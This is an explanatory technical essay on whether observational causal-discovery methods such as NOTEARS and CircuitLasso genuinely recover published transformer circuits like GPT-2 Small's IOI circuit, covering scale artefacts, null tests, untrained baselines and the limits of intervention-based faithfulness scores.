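These figures assume Gaussian data and a single predictor. With several predictors, the part of *y* that the others don't explain replaces *y*, but scale plays the same role. Head outputs may also grow less than the stream.

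This could produce a false match even though every arrow points in the right direction. The Name Movers are late in the IOI circuit, so many of the published connections run into late heads. If targets with large activations receive more arrows by chance, a learned graph will tend to include more of those connections whether or not they are real.

*Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Application to Neural Semantic Basis Discovery* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2013) studies a general form of this problem, in which several regression targets share one penalty. The usual theory sets the penalty according to the noisiest target, which makes it too strong for the less noisy ones. In a transformer whose scale grows with depth, a penalty strong enough to exclude false arrows into late components could therefore remove real arrows into early ones.

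Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add up the lengths of the errors, ‖*y* − *ax*‖, instead of their squares. With one predictor and an ordinary L1 penalty, the condition for an arrow then becomes |*r*| > λ, which doesn't depend on the target's scale. Their own method instead uses penalties that link the targets.

A simpler solution is to standardize the targets as well as the predictors. The main drawback of standardizing is that it can mislead NOTEARS, which chooses directions by comparing errors across variables. This drawback disappears when the order is known, because each regression is separate and dividing a target by its standard deviation only divides all its coefficients by the same number.

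Late components would still receive more false arrows because they have more possible sources. In GPT-2 Small, a head in layer 11 could receive arrows from 132 heads in earlier layers, while a head in layer 1 could receive them from only 12. If each unrelated pair had a 1% chance of an arrow, the late head would receive 1.3 false arrows on average and the early head 0.12.

### Does CircuitLasso have this problem?

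CircuitLasso's published objective has a single λ for all targets, so scale could affect its choice of arrows. But the paper doesn't report the λ used on InterpBench or any cutoff for the converted coefficients. The only λ it reports, 10⁻⁵, is for predicting a label from the last layer's features, where the problem can't arise because there is only one target. The solver also works through a series of penalties, and if the researchers chose one for each target in proportion to that target's scale, the effect would disappear.

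The InterpBench results don't settle the question. Nearly all the models had no false arrows, so large targets can't have received many. A Lasso penalty that was too strong for small targets could explain some of the missed arrows, but EAP and EAP-ig, which don't use the Lasso, also missed many.

If there is a cutoff, scale could enter a second time. For a single predictor, the converted coefficient has absolute value

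$$\frac{|r|\cdot\lVert y\rVert-\lambda}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

where *x* is now in its original units. A fixed cutoff would favour arrows from components with small activations into components with large ones, much as it does in NOTEARS.

The paper also doesn't mention centring the variables or including an intercept. Without either, *r* is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, which depends on their means. In the first section's table, the middle head's activations are 100, 100, 100, 100 and the late head's are 98, 102, 98, 102. The middle head never varies, so it can't explain the late head's variation. Yet the cosine is 0.9998, and an uncentred regression would probably produce an arrow. The target's length would also include its mean, so growth in the mean alone would lower the threshold.

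### Wrong arrows with the right order

The Lasso can draw false arrows even when the order is known, all predictors have the same scale and data are unlimited. Suppose two early heads, A and B, are independent with variance 1. A middle head C and a late head D both read them:

$$C=\tfrac23A+\tfrac23B+\tfrac13N_C,\qquad D=A+B+N_D$$

The noise terms have variance 1, so C also has variance 1. D doesn't read C, so the correct weights into D are 1 from A, 1 from B and 0 from C.

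But C contains most of the information in A + B, and 1.5C approximates that sum with a total weight of 1.5 instead of 2. The L1 penalty therefore shifts some of the weight to C. If we average the squared error over prompts, halve it and set λ to 0.1, the weights are 0.7 from A, 0.7 from B and 0.3 from C, so the false arrow from C reaches the usual cutoff of 0.3. For any smaller positive λ, C's weight is 3λ. Such cases may be common in transformers, because many later components can read the same earlier outputs from the residual stream.

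Shojaie and Michailidis proved that the ordinary Lasso finds the true network only under strict assumptions. They recommend the adaptive Lasso, which runs a second regression that penalizes a weight more heavily if it was small in the first. In the example, dividing each penalty by the corresponding weight from the first regression would make the penalty on C more than twice the penalty on A or B, and the false arrow would disappear.

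This remedy also needs variables on a common scale, because an arrow into a large target can have a large weight even if the correlation is weak. The original method assumes the variables are centred and scaled so that every noise variance is 1.

### Connections between features

Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. They used 8,551 sentences from a grammar dataset and regressed each layer's 32,768 features on the previous layer's features. In this version, an influence that skips a layer can appear only indirectly, through features in the skipped layer.

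They describe the result as a "dependency skeleton" and warn against interpreting its weights as exact causal effects. They give an example of a spurious arrow from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". They suggest the two concepts often occur in the same sentences, and the dataset does include "He said that himself was hungry." The layer order can't prevent this error, because the arrow already points from the earlier layer to the later one.

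To explain the model's grammar judgements, they rank last-layer features by the size of their coefficients, then trace each important feature back to its most influential parents. Scale can affect these rankings. If two parents are equally correlated with a target and uncorrelated with each other, but one has a tenth of the other's standard deviation, the converted coefficient of the smaller-scale parent will be about ten times as large. The paper's alternative score for single prompts multiplies the coefficient by the feature's activation, which cancels out any change of units. However, the circuits in the main text use the coefficients alone.

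Yin and colleagues tested the circuits in two ways. First, they removed features from GPT-2 Small itself and measured the effect on its grammar judgements. CircuitLasso performed about as well as SHIFT, a method that chooses features by intervention, and this supports CircuitLasso's choice of features. Second, they removed arrows by setting their coefficients to zero. As in Causal Concept Graphs, this changes only the fitted linear model, so it can't show whether GPT-2 Small uses those connections.

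## How can a real match be told from an artefact?

A learned graph can match a published circuit because the components are connected, because they respond to the same features of the prompt, or because the learning method inferred the layer order from the variance of the activations. Researchers can tell these explanations apart with a series of checks, most of which need only the recorded activations. No published study seems to have applied the whole series to a transformer, so most of the numbers below come from calculation.

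### Did variance supply the directions?

The easiest check is to take every pair of components in different layers and see whether the later one has the higher variance across prompts. The share of pairs where it does is varsortability, computed with the known layer order instead of the true graph. Repeating the count with R² in place of variance shows whether the correlations also reveal the layer order, which matters if the researcher standardizes the data.

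Together, the two shares show how far we can trust the arrows' directions, though neither is evidence for or against the circuit. If both are near 0.5, they can't explain why nearly all of a graph's arrows run forward, so the directions are some evidence that the method works on these data. If the variance share is near 1, we should ignore the directions.

The share is noisy in small graphs. For example, 12 heads, with three in each of four layers, form 54 pairs in different layers. Even if variance is unrelated to depth, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.13. A share of 0.65 would therefore be weak evidence of a trend in the model, although it could still bias the direction of the arrows in this particular graph. R² is also inflated when there are too few prompts. If we record 26 unrelated heads on 40 prompts, the other 25 will appear to explain about 64% of each head's variance.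 With 300 prompts, the figure falls to 8%.

Next, we can run sortnregress, which Reisach and colleagues proposed as a diagnostic, and compare it with the same regressions in a random order. If sorting by variance matches the circuit as well as NOTEARS does, while random orders do much worse, variance is enough to explain the directions. The circuit could still be real, because the regressions can find real connections once the order is right. If NOTEARS finds clearly more of the circuit's arrows than sortnregress, it has used something besides the marginal variances. That information could still come from scale, since squared error depends on the variance left in each component after accounting for earlier ones.

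A more direct test is to change the scale and see whether the graph changes. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* gives a small example in which repeatedly doubling one variable's variance changed its arrows from outgoing to incoming. The nonlinear version of NOTEARS has the same problem. For activations, we can multiply each node variable by its own constant so that variance falls with depth instead of rising. In the earlier example of two unconnected heads with a correlation of 0.5, NOTEARS drew a forward arrow with a weight of 0.78. If we swap the two heads' variances, it draws a backward arrow with the same weight.

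Randomly rescaling the activations many times shows which arrows got their direction from scale, because those arrows flip. The direction of the others must come from the correlations, which could themselves reflect layer order if R² changes steadily with depth. The researcher should also check which links survive, regardless of direction. If the circuit's links disappear, the match depended on the units and we should discard it. This check requires converting the weights to standardized units before applying the cutoff. Otherwise, links may vanish only because the same cutoff now requires a stronger correlation.

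### Comparing with graphs that already know the order

If the architecture supplies the directions, the remaining question is whether the method found the right arrows among the legal ones, which run from an earlier layer to a later one. Arrows between heads in the same layer can help answer this because we know they are false. The 12-head example has 12 such pairs. Suppose NOTEARS links three of them (25%) and 12 of the 54 legal pairs (22%). Shared responses to the prompt could then account for every arrow in the graph. If it links none of the 12 same-layer pairs, that is some evidence that the legal arrows reflect more than shared responses, since this would happen only about 5% of the time at a rate of 22%. The comparison is rough because heads in the same layer may resemble one another more or less than heads in different layers.

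We can then remove the illegal arrows and test the rest. Petersen derived an exact test for links without directions. If a method places its links at random, the number that match the reference follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn. Petersen conjectures that no such simple result exists for directions, because an arrow that would close a cycle is ruled out by the arrows already placed. But no set of legal arrows in a transformer can form a cycle, so the same formula works for arrows if we count only legal pairs:

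$$p=\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{M-m}{e-k}}{\binom{M}{e}}$$

Here *M* is the number of legal pairs, *m* the number of arrows in the published circuit, *e* the number in the learned graph and *t* the number that appear in both. The result is the probability that *e* legal arrows chosen at random would include at least *t* of the circuit's arrows.

Suppose that the published circuit and the learned graph each have 12 legal arrows, and five of them match. The score looks very different depending on the random graphs we compare it with:

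| Random graphs | Matches expected | p-value for five matches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 arrows in a random order | 1.09 | 0.0015 |
| 12 links, ignoring direction | 2.18 | 0.034 |
| 12 arrows that respect the layers | 2.67 | 0.079 |

(The first p-value treats each arrow's direction as a separate coin toss.)

A researcher using the usual comparison would report strong evidence for the circuit. The evidence is weak when the graph is compared with graphs that respect the layers, and the graph would need a sixth match to reach p = 0.016. Even then, its SHD would be 12, the same as an empty graph's, so a graph can do better than chance and still describe the circuit badly. The p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the penalty and cutoff without looking at the published circuit.

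Under this test, a method can still score better by drawing more arrows into late layers, where activations may be larger. A stricter comparison adapts *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023), which compares how often a graph contradicts the data with how often versions of it with shuffled nodes do. For a circuit, we can shuffle the heads within each layer, which keeps the number of arrows between any two layers fixed. Three heads in each of four layers allow 1,296 arrangements. If the learned graph matches the published circuit better than nearly all of its shuffled versions do, the match depends on the particular heads and not only on their layers. It could still reflect which heads respond to the same words.

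A graph can also fit the data better than random graphs and still be wrong. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) tested a graph made by reversing the direction of the recorded calls between services in a cloud-computing system. The graph seemed to represent the data better than random, but for several anomalies the test rejected it as the true graph.

### Untrained models and unrelated tasks

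*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. The paper gives a similar example for a language model with random weights. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews appeared to correlate with sentiment when the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. Correction would remove this error, but the paper warns that other false findings remain large compared with chance, and only a comparison with a randomised network exposes them.

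To test NOTEARS, we can run an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small on the IOI prompts, record the same heads and compare the graph NOTEARS produces with the published circuit. The untrained model hasn't learned the circuit, so a good match would suggest an artefact. With *B* untrained copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is just under 0.05 for 20 copies. If one of the 20 copies matches the circuit as well as the trained model does, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.10.

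A poor match in the untrained copies doesn't fully rule out that the trained model's match is an artefact. In a pre-LN model, variance grows more slowly with depth before training than after, so an untrained copy may contain a weaker cue to the layer order. We can correct for this by rescaling each head's node variable in the untrained copy to have the same variance as in the trained model.

Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* requires an untrained-model baseline and another that replaces the circuit's activations with random vectors. The second would be too easy for NOTEARS to beat, because independent random vectors are nearly uncorrelated. NOTEARS would draw few arrows between them even if its arrows in the real model were wrong.

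It also helps to run the same heads on another task. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* defines a selectivity ratio, which is the drop in a circuit's score from its own task to a related one, divided by the score on its own task. The page recommends subject-verb agreement as the comparison for IOI and describes modular arithmetic as too different to be informative. If the learned graph matches eight of the circuit's 12 arrows on IOI prompts and seven on agreement prompts, the ratio is only 0.13, which suggests that the match has little to do with IOI. If it matches only three on agreement prompts, the ratio is 0.63, above the page's threshold of 0.5 for strong specificity. A low ratio isn't proof of an artefact, because the model may use the same connections in both tasks.

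### What does an intervention add?

A learned graph can pass all these checks and still link two unconnected heads that respond to the same words. An intervention can show whether two heads are connected because it changes one head while the prompt stays the same.

If the arrow between the two heads with a correlation of 0.5 is real, raising the earlier head's node variable by 1 should raise the later head's by about 0.78, the learned weight. If the heads only share a cause, the later head shouldn't change. We could test this by patching the earlier head and recording the later one, while holding the components between them at their original values to isolate the direct connection. But patching changes all 768 numbers in the earlier head's output, so the later head might respond to something that the node variable doesn't measure.

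*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference using three levels of causal claim. Observations support claims about association, interventions support claims about the effects of a change, and counterfactual claims concern what would have happened on one particular prompt. Evidence from one level doesn't justify claims at the next. Mechanistic Validity's C09 page uses evidence from the first level for a claim at the second when it treats a match as confirmation of a circuit's connectivity. The practice is common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology more than to unreliable findings.

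Interventions also have limits. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching can show that changing a set of components is sufficient to change the model's behaviour, but not that the set is necessary or the only one that would work. Redundancy can also hide a component's role, because removing the component may have little effect if others compensate for it.

Lin and Liu list assumptions that patching relies on but papers seldom state. One is that the patch doesn't activate a parallel pathway the model wouldn't normally use. They cite a study by Makelov and others in which patching the direction for a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it did the same.

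Lin and Liu's main argument is that "validation is not identification". A validation score measures how well a proposed mechanism fits some test, whereas identification requires reasons to think that only that mechanism could have produced the result. By this standard, a low SHD is a validation score. A paper reporting one would also have to state whether it makes a causal claim, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if they fail. For NOTEARS, the assumptions would include that no common causes are omitted and that the scale of the activations is meaningful. The rescaling check tests the second, but none of the checks on recorded activations can rule out a common cause. Lin and Liu recognise that such lists could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests.

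### How reliable are interventional scores?

Interventional studies often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when researchers replace the activations outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

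where *m* measures the model's preference between two answers. A value of 1 means that the circuit shows the same preference as the full model. The benchmark measures *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One summary score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve and rewards components that help the model. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

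The table shows some of the results for IOI. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, measured on a small model trained to implement a known circuit.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP-ig | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
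| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching gives the best circuit for GPT-2 Small, but in a different model, whose circuit is known, it ranks that circuit's connections worse than random scores do. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many together. This result doesn't show that the GPT-2 Small circuit is wrong, since it comes from another model. But a low CMD can't show that the circuit's connections are right either, because nobody knows the true circuit of GPT-2 Small.

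The choice of score matters too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help performance and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, because including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that faithfulness was also very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation, meaning how researchers replace activations.

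Interventional scores therefore also need null comparisons. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of randomly sampled circuits and lets the researcher choose how demanding the test is. MIB samples its random circuits from connections that exist in the model, so they respect the layer order.

### When do two methods count as independent evidence?

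Where Mechanistic Validity requires two families of methods to agree, it also requires that they share no major assumptions. It measures agreement with the Jaccard index (the number of components both methods select divided by the number at least one selects), which must be at least 0.5. By the project's estimates, activation patching and a classifier based on weights reach about 0.67 on IOI, but two similar methods have almost no overlap on subject-verb agreement.

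For NOTEARS, it makes more sense to compare arrows than components. The C09 script records only the heads in the candidate circuit, so both methods start with the same components, and the component index could be 1 whatever arrows NOTEARS draws. With 12 arrows in each graph, an arrow index of 0.5 requires eight shared arrows. Random graphs that respect the layer order would have that many only about once in 6,000 tries, so layer order alone can't explain a pass.

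Agreement on edge direction still adds no evidence for the circuit. Patching a component can't change an earlier one, so an interventional graph follows the layer order however the model works. If variance grows with depth, a NOTEARS graph will tend to follow that order too. In the six-component example, a pass under the five-edit rule is about ten times weaker evidence for the circuit if the random graphs also follow the layer order. A researcher who already has an interventional graph should compare against random graphs of this kind, because comparing against unrestricted ones counts the architecture a second time.

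Agreement on which legal pairs have arrows is more informative, because NOTEARS and patching tend to make different mistakes. Heads that respond to the prompt in similar ways can mislead NOTEARS but not a well-controlled patch. Redundant components can hide a connection's effect on the model's answer from patching, while leaving the correlation that NOTEARS relies on. The two methods aren't fully independent if they use the same prompts and preselected heads, since both could then pick up a pattern that exists only in that prompt template.

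Mechanistic Validity describes a useful further test, taken from Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper on measurement. Two methods' graphs of the same circuit should be more alike than one method's graphs of different circuits. If the NOTEARS graph for IOI looks more like the NOTEARS graph for subject-verb agreement than like the patching graph for IOI, the result probably comes from the method rather than the circuit.

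### Using observational methods to propose candidates

Recording activations takes little compute, and the recordings can be reused. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so testing how each direct connection affects the model's answer on 300 prompts would take about 2.9 million patched runs. Recording the activations would take 300 ordinary runs. Mueller and colleagues didn't run exact patching on their two largest models because of the compute required. Recording has a much smaller advantage over EAP, which estimates every effect from a few passes. But EAP usually needs pairs of contrasting prompts, and a researcher studying a new behaviour may not know which contrast to use.

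The benchmark also suggests that methods without interventions can find useful candidates. Information flow routes, which selects a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, tied with EAP-ig in ranking the connections of the known circuit. Its CMD was better than random in 8 of the 11 combinations of model and task, though usually much worse than EAP-ig's.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Mechanistic Validity includes tests of necessity and sufficiency, both of which use interventions, in its minimum requirements for a first publication about a circuit. A researcher could use a learned graph to choose which connections to test first. Ranking the 9,504 pairs with the layer order supplied and keeping the top 5% would leave 475 connections to patch. The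 ranking could miss many real connections, since CircuitLasso found only 43% of the true arrows in the InterpBench models. Patching a random sample of the rejected pairs would give an estimate of how many real connections were missed.
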